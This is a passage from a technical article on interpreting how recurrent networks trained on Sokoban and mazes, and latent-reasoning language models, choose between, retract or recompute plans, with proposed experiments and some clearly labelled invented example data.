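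Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism in the real network by setting the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, as in the middle column. This is good causal evidence that these connections suppress the losing route, though it comes from a single level. The edit is also rather coarse. Some connections between direction channels help a path turn, so cutting them all removes more than the inhibition.

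The researchers also tracked the kernels through training with the measure

(*self* − *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|),

where *self* is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and *cross* is the average weight between different directions. The measure started near −1 and reached +1 after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. It equals 1 as soon as *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are, so early inhibition may have been too weak to choose between routes. Both weights kept growing afterwards, to about 0.5 and −0.2. Most of the networks trained from other random starts show the same pattern of weights.

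### A losing plan need not be a failed one

The clearest example of the network rejecting a good plan comes from a level with two routes of different lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing before the target. The network completed both, then chose the longer one and deleted the shorter. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short route.

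The deleted seven-square route had nothing wrong with it. It reached the target in fewer steps than the other route, but the network dropped it because the other route arrived with a higher activation. An observer who started watching the arrows late might have mistaken its disappearance for a retraction and looked for an obstacle.

Removing the inhibition between directions should help distinguish suppression by a rival from retraction after a failure. A route that was losing to a rival should then survive, as it did in the level with two equal routes. A route that has run into a wall should still shrink, because the negative values spread along it through the kernels of its own direction. On the backtrack level, one could remove the inhibition between "down" and "right" at the junction D1 and leave the turning connections alone. If the upward path still faded after the collision, its failure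 would be enough to remove it. If it survived beside the new route, that rival must have helped suppress it in the unedited network. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report this experiment.

Two strong activations on one square can belong to the same plan. A short-term channel may represent a push to make now, while a long-term channel represents a push to make later. Once the first push is complete, the leading direction at that square changes because the plan is proceeding as intended. An observer should therefore trace each route back to its box before counting two activations as competing plans.

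### Search without adopting a route

Some systems search without committing to any route, so they have nothing to retract. The FAR.AI maze network that fills in dead ends seems to work this way. Its mazes have no loops, so exactly one route joins the start to the goal, and the network can find it by elimination. When all but one of the exits at an intersection turn out to be dead ends, the intersection becomes the tip of a longer dead end, and the network continues filling from there.

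A readout that treated every undecided square as part of the route would make dead-end filling look like backtracking. In the example maze, the left branch would appear in the plan and then vanish from L3 to L1, the same order in which the depth-first program removes it. The timing would differ in a larger maze. Filling starts at all the dead ends at once, including ones that no sensible plan would enter, and takes about as long as the longest branch requires. Depth-first search spends time on each dead end it enters, so two false branches take longer than one.

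The method works only when there are no loops. If two routes lead to the goal, neither contains a dead end, so the filling would stop with both still open. Something like the Sokoban network's winner-takes-all mechanism would then have to select one.

### A whole frontier in one vector

The other example comes from language models that reason without words. A language model ordinarily writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each token back in as input. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the model's last hidden vector goes straight back in as the next input. These vectors, called latent thoughts, can each be a sum of several options, whereas a word has to name one.

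Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a small model can use such sums to search a graph. The model receives a list of one-way connections between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, and it has to say which destination the start leads to. Let *V*(*c*) be the set of nodes within *c* steps of the start, and let *u*(*v*) be the vector for node *v*, with all node vectors at right angles and of length 1. There are weights for a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that make the latent thought after *c* steps equal to

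*t*(*c*) = (1 / √|*V*(*c*)|) × sum of *u*(*v*) over all *v* in *V*(*c*).

The proof is by induction. The first layer copies each connection's two endpoints to the input position that represents it. In the second layer, the current thought gives weight to each connection that leaves a node already in the sum, then adds the node at the other end. A final operation removes very small values and makes the rest equal, which gives the formula for *c* + 1. To answer, the model picks whichever of the two destinations has the larger share of the sum.

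In the example maze, the sum after seven steps contains squares 0 to 6, L1 and R1, each with weight 1/√9, or one third. Two steps later it also contains L2, L3, R2 and R3. The left branch adds no new squares after its dead end, but its existing squares stay in the sum until the final step. The network never commits to the left branch or retracts it.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on part of ProsQA, a set of artificial logic questions that amount to finding a route through a graph. The model answered nearly all the questions correctly, whereas a 12-layer model that reasoned in words answered 83 per cent correctly. They then used the inner product to measure how similar each latent thought was to each node vector. Reachable nodes were more similar to the thought than unreachable ones. Nodes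 on the frontier, exactly as many steps from the start as the model had taken, were more similar than other reachable nodes, and nodes on the correct route were the most similar.

The model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, follows the same order. The table shows the average total attention to a connection, grouped by the node where the connection starts. The groups overlap because the reachable set includes the frontier, which includes the correct route.

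| Connections | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From unreachable nodes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From reachable nodes | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| From frontier nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first step, the correct route receives only about 1.2 times the frontier average, so the model does spread its attention over the options. By step 4 the ratio is 3.7, so the trained model clearly favours that route, whereas the theoretical model weights every node equally. A readout of only the top-ranked node would miss the other candidates, and could show a reversal if a different node moved to the top.

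Each training example shows only one correct route, so it isn't obvious why training should produce this spread. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on a simplified version of the model. They define *μ* as how strongly a thought responds to connections leaving its own nodes. A new node with two incoming connections from the current set gets twice the contribution of a node with one. If *μ* is very large, this difference makes the model commit to the better-connected node, whether or not it leads to the goal.

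They prove that under Coconut training *μ* rises and then levels off, unless the correct next node is the one with the most incoming connections, in which case *μ* grows without limit. In a trained model, they tracked the difference in raw attention score between frontier connections and all others. It levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the training data. This fits the theory, but the difference measures how well the model separates the frontier from everything else and doesn't directly show how evenly it treats the candidates on the frontier.

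### The dispute over superposition

Two papers suggest that this kind of parallel search depends on how a model was trained. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared Coconut models trained from scratch with ones made by fine-tuning (further training) existing language models. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added a control that replaced the latent thoughts with fixed, learned tokens. Both groups removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy on ProsQA or a simplified version of it.

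| Model | Source | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Aswal and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 with fixed tokens | Aswal and colleagues | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Two layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 94.5% | 13.8% |
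| Eight layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 95.2% | 53.0% |

The fine-tuned models hardly need their latent thoughts for this task. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded the thoughts of fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already dominant at the first step and remained so, so the model seems to compute the answer while reading the question and then carry it forward. Aswal and colleagues also found that probability gradually concentrated on nodes that lead to the goal in their control, so this supposed signature of parallel search can't show that feeding thoughts back produces a search. They add that most of the probability was on correct candidates from early on, whereas superposition requires wrong candidates to be present too.

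These objections seem decisive for the fine-tuned models but mostly don't affect the result of Zhu and colleagues, who trained their model from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues themselves find signs of superposition in models trained this way, but their removal test is harder to interpret for these models. Guessing between two possible destinations would give about 50 per cent accuracy, so the 13.8 per cent accuracy after removing the thoughts suggests that the removal also disrupts how the model produces an answer.

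A mixture can also contain things that aren't alternatives. In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) train each latent thought to be a weighted sum of the successive tokens in one reasoning step, such as the parts of "5+3=8". They prove that such thoughts can also carry a whole search frontier. But it would be wrong to conclude from decoding "5" and "3" that the model was choosing between them, just as it would be wrong to treat an earlier and a later push in Sokoban as alternatives.

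### Tests for a runner-up plan

The simplest test is to decode the second-best plan before the switch. In the example maze, this means measuring how far the decoded right branch extends past the junction while the left branch is still the stronger plan. The measurement needs a baseline, such as the same maze with the right branch walled off, to show how much activation appears there without a usable route.

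Changes in total strength can help too. In the invented data for the rival explanations, the confidences in "left" and "right" add up to 0.96 or 0.97 at every tick when the candidates are parallel. In the backtrack, the total falls from 0.91 to 0.45, then rises again as the new route strengthens. A shift in the ratio at a constant total therefore suggests parallel candidates, while a dip before the new route appears suggests that the network removed the old plan first. A fall after the new route has taken over is weak evidence of a backtrack, because winner-takes-all inhibition can remove the losing plan even if nothing was wrong with it. The dip may last only one tick, and recomputation could also produce one.

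An experimenter could test whether the network relies on a stored runner-up plan by holding the right branch's activations at zero while the left branch still leads, until just before the expected switch. This should delay or prevent the switch if the network relies on the stored route, but make little difference if it normally builds the right branch after the left one fails. The edit has to cover every channel for that direction because the Sokoban network keeps several copies. Deleting an unrelated route of the same length would show how much delay the disturbance itself causes.

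The last test is whether the alternative starts only after the first plan fails. Suppose the experimenter lengthens the left branch so that the network reaches its dead end six ticks later. The right branch should also start about six ticks later if it grows in response to the failure, but at its usual time if it grows in parallel. The levels would have to be large, because from the outset the network can detect a wall up to four squares away.

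### Networks that do both

The backtrack level combines competition and pruning. Both the upward continuation and the turn are active as soon as the path reaches D1. Winner-takes-all selection explains why the turn was weak at first, and pruning explains why it could be selected later.

In the toy model, too, a little support for "right" has no effect once "down" is at full strength. Something has to weaken "down" first, and the negative values from a wall could do so.

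The choice between "parallel" and "backtracking" therefore combines two questions: when the network built the new route and what removed the old one.

| | A failure removed the old route | A stronger rival removed the old route |
|---|---|---|
| New route built afterwards or only at the end | Backtrack | Displacement by a route that has just arrived |
| New route already complete | Switch to a stored alternative | Selection between parallel candidates |

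Bush and colleagues' long-corridor levels may belong in the top right cell, since the old push disappears when a new path reaches it. The level with two equal routes belongs in the bottom right. Some cases will fall between the rows, because a network can have half of the new route ready when the old one fails.

The backtrack level fits best in the top left cell if, before the collision, the turn at D1 was only a square or two long. A turn that short would play the same role as the untried exit that a depth-first program remembers. Checking this would require measuring how far the alternative extends from D1 in all the box channels at every tick before the path hits the wall at D3.

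## Was the old plan revised, or was a new one computed from scratch?

A network that retracts only the left branch of the example maze ends with the same route to the goal as one that discards its whole plan and starts again. An observer can tell the two processes apart only by examining the steps leading to the final plan or by changing the network's initial hidden state.

### Why a strict restart would repeat the mistake

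If the board hasn't changed, logic alone rules out that the network replaced its first plan by emptying its hidden state completely and starting again. The weights are fixed, so the hidden state and the board together determine what the network computes next. If it planned the left branch first when it started from an empty hidden state, it would do the same after a complete reset, and would repeat this cycle forever.

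Two less strict kinds of recomputation remain possible. The network could wipe the plan but keep a trace of the failure, such as a negative value on L1. Alternatively, it could run two computations from the start, a quick one that produces the left branch and a slower one that works out the right branch from the board and eventually overwrites the quick result. If the slower computation never uses the left-hand plan, erasing that plan early should not change the new plan or the tick at which it appears.

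After the board changes, a network can produce a different plan by computing one from scratch. Levels that change partway through are therefore a good place to compare revising the old plan with computing a new one.

### Path independence

Some recurrent networks reach the same end state from any starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. One of their examples is the rule

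*x*(new) = (*x* + 1) / 2,

which approaches 1 from any starting value. The rule *x*(new) = *x* + 1 is path dependent, because its result depends on the starting value and on the number of repetitions.

They argue that a useful path-independent network must apply the same weights and receive its input again on every pass. The DRC does both, but that doesn't guarantee that it is path-independent.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two inputs, then run it again on each input, starting from the other's end state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new end states for the same input, with a maximum of 1. They also search for starting states that make the network go wrong. The table gives their results for two networks on 13-by-13 mazes.

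| Network | Similarity score | Mazes solved from the usual start | Mazes solved from the worst starts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |

A path-independent network reaches the same final plan whether or not it used the old one, so only the trajectory can provide evidence of which it did. The starting state can still affect how long the network takes. For example, repeatedly replacing *x* with (*x* + 1) / 2 halves its distance to 1 each time. Coming within 0.01 of 1 takes seven repetitions from 0, four from 0.9, and ten from −9. Similarly, a network could finish sooner from a nearly correct old plan than from scratch, and later from a badly wrong one.

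In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained maze networks to continue from partial solutions. They ran a network for a random number of iterations, then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting state after a further random number. When few iterations remain, this training favours using the partial solution. Yet when they set the hidden state to zero after 50 iterations, with the maze already solved, the network solved it again from the input. A network that can plan from scratch may therefore not normally do so, and solving the maze after its state is cleared is weak evidence that it recomputes its plan in normal operation.

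The end state can be a cycle rather than a single point. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that one of Bansal and colleagues' networks solved a 19-by-19 maze correctly while its hidden state kept alternating between two points. Anil and colleagues count such cycles as path independent if the network reaches the same cycle from every start. Experimenters should therefore compare decoded plans rather than wait for the hidden state to stop changing. The question of how a network reached its end state also applies to fixed points in hierarchical reasoning models, a family of looped networks that solve puzzles.

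The maze results may not carry over to Sokoban. The networks trained on mazes without loops, which have only one correct route. A Sokoban level often has several solutions, so an old plan has more opportunity to influence the final one. Knutson and colleagues also report that the same maze network's output matched dead-end filling on 98.8 per cent of about 143,000 test mazes, so the network may never adopt a route that it could later revise.

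### What the Sokoban network carries from move to move

If the Sokoban network recomputed its plan from the board at every move, erasing the stored plan would do little harm. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium-difficulty levels. At each step, they replaced the stored values of selected channels with values the network produces from the previous board alone, starting from an empty hidden state.

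| Channels replaced | Number of channels | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

After the replacement, the channels still hold partial path segments. The previous board differs from the current one by at most one move, and three ticks on it are enough to start segments at the boxes and targets and extend them several squares. The network then gets another three ticks on the current board. It can rebuild short routes, but it loses whatever took longer to compute, such as the far end of a long route or the effect of a dead end it met several moves earlier. The 57.6 per cent measures the value of this older planning.

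The random selection is a useful control because it is the same size as the group of other channels. Replacing it did about four times as much damage. If damage were proportional to the number of path channels replaced, replacing 37 of the 59 would cause a drop of 36.1 per cent, close to the observed 41.3. The 22 untouched path channels apparently did little to restore the information lost from the other 37. Some of the damage may come from mixing old and fresh values, which could leave the channels with contradictory plans.

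The researchers also replaced stored values with their averages at the first tick of every step. Replacing the memory grid *c* reduced performance by 21.28 per cent, while replacing the output *h* left the network unable to solve any level. They infer that most information from earlier steps travels through *h*. The complete failure is poor evidence for a stored plan, because replacing the output gate, which the network recomputes at every tick, had the same effect. But it suggests that properly clearing the hidden state requires clearing both *c* and *h*.

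The channel replacements are strong evidence that the network builds its plans over several moves, but they do not show what it does when part of a plan fails. A network that built a plan over ten moves, wiped it at the first failure and built another over the next ten would also perform worse if someone kept erasing its stored values.

The experiment with preset 13-square and 7-square routes bears more directly on path independence. The board was the same in both versions, but the network's final choice reversed when one more square of the longer route was left out of the starting hidden state.

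From an empty hidden state, the network would probably have chosen the 7-square route, because a shorter route usually connects sooner. It evidently extended the routes already in its hidden state rather than computing a new plan from the board, so it is not path independent on this level. The experiment is limited because it covers only one level, the researchers wrote the routes by hand, and neither route failed. But for a path-dependent network, the final plan can help show whether the network revised the old one, provided the old plan contained something a fresh plan would not.

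### Walls that appear or vanish

Bush and colleagues built five levels in which a new wall appears after the first step and blocks a box's planned route. In all five, the decoded plan then changes to another route. In one level, the plan first takes the central box straight down to a target. After the wall appears, the plan takes the box left, down and then right to the same target.

These levels are attractive as a test because the experimenters know exactly when the old plan became unworkable. But the published pictures show the network's state only after the last tick of each of the first six steps. By the first picture after the change, the network has already processed the new board for three ticks. If it erased a route and rebuilt most of it in that time, the picture could look the same as if it had edited the route.

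Bush and colleagues do not measure how many ticks the repair took or whether the routes of the other three boxes stayed in place. For the blocked box, there may be no part of the old route to preserve, because in the example the old route leaves the box downward and the new one leaves it to the left. Revision and recomputation would then differ only in what happens to the routes of the other boxes.

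The levels with vanishing walls are more informative because the plan did not always change. A network that computed its plan from scratch on the new board should find the shorter route in all five levels, but in two of them the decoded plan kept the longer route. This is expected if the network carries its plan forward and changes it only when something disturbs it. A run with the wall missing from the start would confirm that the network can find the shorter route in those two levels.

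The plan changed in both levels where the wall vanished after the first step, in one of the two where it vanished after the second, but not in the only level where it vanished after the third. By then, winner-takes-all inhibition may have made the old route too strong for a new one to displace. But a later removal also leaves fewer pictures that could show a change, and five levels are too few to establish a trend.

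### How long revision and recomputation should take

A revised plan should usually appear sooner than a recomputed one if most of the old plan is still usable. Suppose a network can add or remove one square per tick, plans only forward from the start, and has just found the left branch of the example maze closed. To revise its plan, it removes L3, L2 and L1 and adds R1 to R4, which takes seven ticks. To recompute the plan, it adds squares 1 to 6 and R1 to R4, which takes ten ticks even if wiping the old plan takes none.

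More generally, let *p* be the number of squares from the start to the junction, not counting the start, *f* the length of the failed branch and *n* the length of the new one. Then

revision time = *f* + *n* and recomputation time = *p* + *n*.

Revision is faster only if the failed branch is shorter than the part worth keeping.

| Maze | Revision | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 6, *f* = 3, *n* = 4) | 7 ticks | 10 ticks |
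| Longer corridor (*p* = 12) | 7 ticks | 16 ticks |
| Longer dead end (*f* = 9) | 13 ticks | 10 ticks |

A single measurement of seven ticks would mean little without knowing the network's speed, but comparing several mazes avoids this problem. Lengthening the dead end delays only a revised plan, while lengthening the corridor delays only a recomputed one.

The Sokoban networks extend their plans faster than the imaginary network does. In Bush and colleagues' levels, lengthening the corridor from 2 to 14 squares raised the number of thinking steps needed from zero to three. That is nine more ticks for twelve more squares, or about 1.3 squares per tick. An early picture of the FAR.AI network's backtrack level shows the plan extending 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target. Taufeeque and colleagues write that this took four steps, but according to the caption, the picture shows the fourth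 tick, which would make the speed about two squares per tick.

These networks also plan from both the start and the goal, which speeds up recomputation more than revision. If the plan grows by one square per tick from each end, a network that starts again fills the nine squares between the start and the goal in five ticks. Revision takes three ticks if the segment from the goal grows while the left branch shrinks, or five if growth begins only after the branch is gone.

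| How the plan grows | Revision | Recomputation, 6-square corridor | Recomputation, 20-square corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square per tick, from the start only | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| One square per tick, from both ends | 3 to 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Two squares per tick, from the start only | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Two squares per tick, from both ends | 2 to 3 | 3 | 6 |

At realistic speeds, the two possibilities differ by at most a tick or two in the original maze, and readings taken once per move would miss that. A 20-square corridor makes the difference clearer, but it fits on a standard board only if it winds, and the network may plan turns more slowly than straight lines because its turning kernels are weaker.

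In the one timing available from the backtrack level, the correct route was in place at most twelve ticks after the collision at D3. The network had taken about sixteen ticks to reach that collision. But a restart would not have to repeat the detour from D1 to D3, so twelve ticks might have been enough for a restart too.

### Keeping, clearing or replacing the hidden state

A better comparison would measure the network's planning time on the same changed level. The experimenter lets the network form a plan, then adds a wall that blocks the end of one route. From that point, one run keeps the network's hidden state, another clears it, and a third replaces it with one taken from an unrelated level after the same number of ticks.

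The two measurements that matter are the number of ticks until the decoded plan is valid on the new board and the new plan's overlap with the old one. Overlap is the share of the old plan's still-usable arrows that reappear unchanged in the new plan.

| Hidden state | If the network revises | If the network recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Valid plan after few ticks; high overlap | Same time and overlap as after clearing |
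| Cleared | More ticks; overlap only where a fresh plan would choose the same moves | Baseline for time and overlap |
| From an unrelated level | Probably the most ticks, because the network must first remove an irrelevant plan | About the same as after clearing |

Bansal and colleagues' zeroing experiments and Anil and colleagues' swap experiments are precedents for the last two rows. Those experiments tested where a network ended up, but here it also matters how long the network takes to get there.

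The unrelated state controls for the possibility that any active hidden state lets the network plan faster than an empty one. If the network is fastest with its own state, something specific to the level must be helping. That could be the old plan or information about walls and boxes that the network has already processed. A fourth run could clear only the 59 path channels and keep the other 37, which would remove most of the plan and leave much of the other information.

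Overlap between the old and new plans is most useful as evidence when the shared detail is arbitrary, such as which side of a pillar the route passes. But the Sokoban network breaks ties in a fixed way, so a plan computed from scratch may take the same side every time. The experimenter should first block the usual side so that the old plan takes the unusual one, then reopen the usual side and block the route further on. A revised plan should still pass the pillar on the unusual side, while a recomputed one should return to the usual side. Bush and colleagues' agent kept an outdated route in two levels, which suggests that such a detail can survive.

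It makes sense to report overlap separately for the blocked box and the other three. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network handles each box separately, so it could keep three routes and recompute the fourth from scratch. Overall overlap would then be high even though the network had discarded the blocked box's entire route, including the part before the failed choice. That would be a local restart, which does not meet the definition of a backtrack.

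## Did the network register the failure before it dropped the plan?

A depth-first program checks L3 for exits before it removes L3. In a network, the order of the corresponding events can rule out a backtrack. If the left branch fades at tick 12 and *F*(*L*) becomes active only at tick 14, *F*(*L*) can't have caused the fading.

The expected order proves much less, because an earlier event may share a cause with a later one. In the example maze, the wall behind L3 is four squares from the junction, so the gates at both places receive it directly from the board. The wall could make the activation at L3 negative and, through separate weights, weaken the left turn at the junction one tick later. The negative activation would then come first in every run without helping to cause the weaker left turn.

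Longer dead ends help separate the two cases. A kernel carries a value one square per layer, so a negative value can travel at most three squares per tick. If the negative value causes the retraction, lengthening the dead end from 6 to 18 squares should add at least four ticks to the lag, and the squares in between should weaken one after another. Seeing both effects would still not prove the cause, because another channel could carry information about the wall along the same corridor at the same speed.

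### Signals that could mark a failure

| Candidate signal | When it is available | Published measurements in Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|
| Negative activation at an obstacle | Every layer at every tick | Visible at tick 16 of the backtrack level; no onset times across levels |
| Fall in the network's estimate of its future reward | Once per move, after the third tick | Probes recover the estimate; no timing against changes of plan |
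| Output of a probe trained to detect unworkable plans | Every tick | Apparently none |

The output gate and the module's output can turn negative at different times. Taufeeque and colleagues trace the negative value at D3 to the output gate, which can be negative on a wall square from the first tick because the wall is part of the input. But the module's output is the gate multiplied by tanh(*c*), so it stays near zero until the memory grid holds some value at that square. If the arriving path supplies that value, the output turns negative only when the path reaches the wall. An experimenter should therefore record when each turns negative. A gate that is negative from the start reflects the board, so an output that turns negative when the path arrives is a better candidate for *F*(*L*).

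A fall in estimated reward can't be the failure signal that causes a retraction, because the DRC computes the estimate in the small network at its end, and no connection leads from there back to the hidden state. At best, the fall would indicate some other activation that causes the retraction. Taufeeque and colleagues think the DRC probably computes the estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. In that case the estimate would change after the plan does, and it might even rise when a failed stretch disappears, since fewer planned steps mean a smaller penalty.

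The labels for training a probe to detect unworkable plans could come from a program that carries out each decoded plan on a copy of the level and records whether the boxes reach their targets. The program would need to try several orders of pushes, because the arrows don't specify one. "The network drops this plan within five ticks" would be a bad label, because a probe trained on it would predict retractions by design and might only detect the first signs that the plan is fading. The probe should also be small, so that it can't compute the failure from the board.

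### How the 512-level test selected its cases

In their 512-level test of the wall edit, Taufeeque and colleagues included a case only if a plan square lost more than half its activation in a single step and a neighbouring square had been negative beforehand. They required the negative square because they needed one to edit. Every drop in the test therefore follows a negative activation, so the test provides no evidence about how often negative activation precedes a drop.

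Two figures would provide that evidence: the share of large drops that follow a negative activation on an adjacent square, and the share of negative activations that no drop follows. Taufeeque and colleagues report neither. The invented counts below are for two networks, each with 21,000 readings of plan squares, 1,000 of which show a large drop.

| Invented counts | Network with a strong link | Network with no link |
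|---|---|---|
| Large drops after a negative neighbour | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Negative neighbours followed by no large drop | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 8,000 of 8,400 (95%) |
| Chance of a large drop with a negative neighbour | 60% | 4.8% |
| Chance of a large drop without one | 0.5% | 4.8% |

The selection rule would yield 900 cases from one network and 400 from the other, and a negative activation would precede every drop in both samples.

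The second network is plausible because many Sokoban routes run alongside walls. If a path channel is usually negative on wall squares, a plan square on such a route has a negative neighbour at every tick, even if nothing is wrong with the route.

The rule is also less strict about the negative activation than about the drop. Any value below zero counts as negative, but a plan square must lose more than half its value in one step to count as dropped. A plan square could fade from 1 to 0.7, then its neighbour could turn slightly negative, and at the next step the plan square could fall to 0.3. This would qualify as a negative activation followed by a drop, even though the plan square began to fade before its neighbour turned negative.

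### Measuring the lag in single runs

A test of the order has to include every retraction, whatever came before it. One procedure would be:

1. On a separate set of levels, fix what counts as an onset. It could be the first tick at which a signal has made half of its typical total change, provided that the change lasts for at least one more tick.
2. Record new runs during forced thinking steps, so that the deletion of completed moves can't pass for a retraction.
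3. Align each run on its own retraction and find the onset of *F*(*L*). The lag is the tick of the retraction minus the tick of that onset.
4. Compare the lags with those from shuffled runs, which pair the *F*(*L*) of one run with the retraction of another.
5. Repeat the measurement on matched levels in which the left branch is open.

An experimenter who reads path channels directly first needs to align the channels' maps with the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels are shifted by a square or two, so without this correction the experimenter may read the wrong neighbouring square.

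These invented onsets come from eight levels of the same size and layout around the junction.

| Run | *F*(*L*) | Retraction | Lag | Same level with the branch open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 3 | Neither event |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 2 | Neither event |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | Neither event |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 4 | *F*(*L*) at 19, no retraction |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 0 | Retraction at 14, no *F*(*L*) |
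| 6 | 12 | 15 | 3 | Neither event |
| 7 | 18 | 16 | −2 | Retraction at 17, no *F*(*L*) |
| 8 | 10 | 13 | 3 | Neither event |

*F*(*L*) comes first in six of the eight runs, with an average lag of two ticks. The shuffled runs make this less convincing, because *F*(*L*) also comes first in 34 of the 56 mismatched pairs (61 per cent), with the same average lag. Shuffling can't change the average lag, which is just the average retraction tick minus the average *F*(*L*) tick.

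The regularity of the lag is better evidence. If the experimenter decided in advance to look for lags of one to four ticks, six of the eight real runs qualify, compared with 16 of the 56 mismatched pairs (29 per cent). About 1.3 per cent of the possible ways of pairing the eight onsets with the eight retractions produce at least six lags in that range.

On the open levels, the network still drops the branch in runs 5 and 7, so the dead end probably wasn't the reason. *F*(*L*) didn't come first in those two runs anyway. In run 4, *F*(*L*) appears without a dead end, so it isn't specific to failure there. That leaves five runs as support, which would be too few for a real study.

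Shuffling works only among comparable levels. Everything happens later in a level with a long corridor, so the onset of *F*(*L*) and the retraction would be correlated across a mixed set even if they were unrelated. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, dealt with a similar problem in monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. They recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex, where some neurons seemed to represent momentary evidence and others accumulated evidence. They first removed the average effect of each strength and direction of motion, then correlated the remaining variation in the two signals at every pair of time points. The accumulated signal correlated with earlier values of the momentary one, and a permutation test showed that these correlations differed from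 those at other pairs of times. They still describe the result as correlative.

### Sensitivity, layers and ties

A more sensitive probe detects its signal earlier, so two simultaneous changes can appear to happen in sequence. Suppose *F*(*L*) starts to rise and the left branch starts to fade at tick 10, each by 10 per cent of its full size per tick. A probe that responds at 20 per cent reacts at tick 12, and one that responds at 50 per cent reacts at tick 15. Using the more sensitive probe for *F*(*L*) and the other for the plan gives a lag of three ticks, and swapping them gives a lag of minus three. Calibrating both probes does not make them equally sensitive, so the experimenter should repeat the analysis at several thresholds and trust the order only if it stays the same when the sensitivities are swapped.

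Standard statistical tools for finding onsets can mislead too. Researchers who record brain waves often use cluster-based permutation tests, which look for clusters of neighbouring time points at which two conditions differ. Rousselet (2024) points out in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* that such a test gives one p-value for the whole cluster and doesn't control errors at individual time points, so it can't establish when the difference began. An earlier simulation he discusses suggested that onsets estimated this way are too late on average and vary widely.

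In the Sokoban network, the layers add a complication because they update in a fixed order within each tick. A signal in the first layer can affect the third layer in the same tick, but a signal in the third layer can't affect the first until the next tick. To keep track, one can number every layer update:

*u* = 3*t* + *d*,

where *t* is the tick, counted from 0, and *d* is the layer, from 1 to 3. A cause must have a lower *u* than its effect.

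This numbering gives a prediction for the backtrack level. The box-right channel that turns negative at D3 is in the third layer, while all six box-down channels that Taufeeque and colleagues list are in the first two. If the box-right channel first turns negative at tick 16 (*u* = 51), it can't weaken the downward pushes at D1 before tick 17 (*u* = 52 for the first layer). If those pushes had already weakened at tick 16, something else must have weakened them.

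The order in which the layers update can also make *F*(*L*) seem to come before the plan even if the two are unrelated. All three layers receive the board, so a change that depends only on the board can appear in the first layer before the third. If the experimenter reads *F*(*L*) from the first layer and the plan from the third, *F*(*L*) will tend to come first. Reading both from the same layer avoids this.

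When readings are taken once per move, which is every three ticks, two events one tick apart fall into the same reading two times out of three, and events two ticks apart do so one time out of three. These ties don't support either order. Bush and colleagues' published examples that show only the last tick of each step can't show the order of events within a move.

### Averages and the dispute over steps and ramps

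Averaging over runs before measuring onsets can reverse the order of the onsets. In the invented runs below, the plan's strength drops from 1 to 0 in a single tick, and *F*(*L*) always appears one tick too late to have caused the drop.

| Run | Plan drops at tick | *F*(*L*) appears at tick | Size of *F*(*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Half of the total change in the average | 10 | 5 | |

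In the average across runs, *F*(*L*) leads by five ticks because run 1 has an early and very large signal. The average plan also declines gradually, from 1 to 0.67, 0.33 and 0, although no individual run's plan does.

Neuroscientists have argued for years about a similar gradual average. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, the average activity of many LIP neurons ramps up or down before the decision, and many researchers took this as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that sudden jumps at different times in different trials would produce the same average. They fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the single-trial activity of 40 neurons, and the stepping model fitted 31 of them better. When they aligned the trials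 on the inferred steps instead of the start of the motion, the average firing rate was nearly constant before and after the step. They acknowledged that this result alone did not rule out ramps, because a stepping model fitted to a noisy ramp may place a step where the ramp is steepest.

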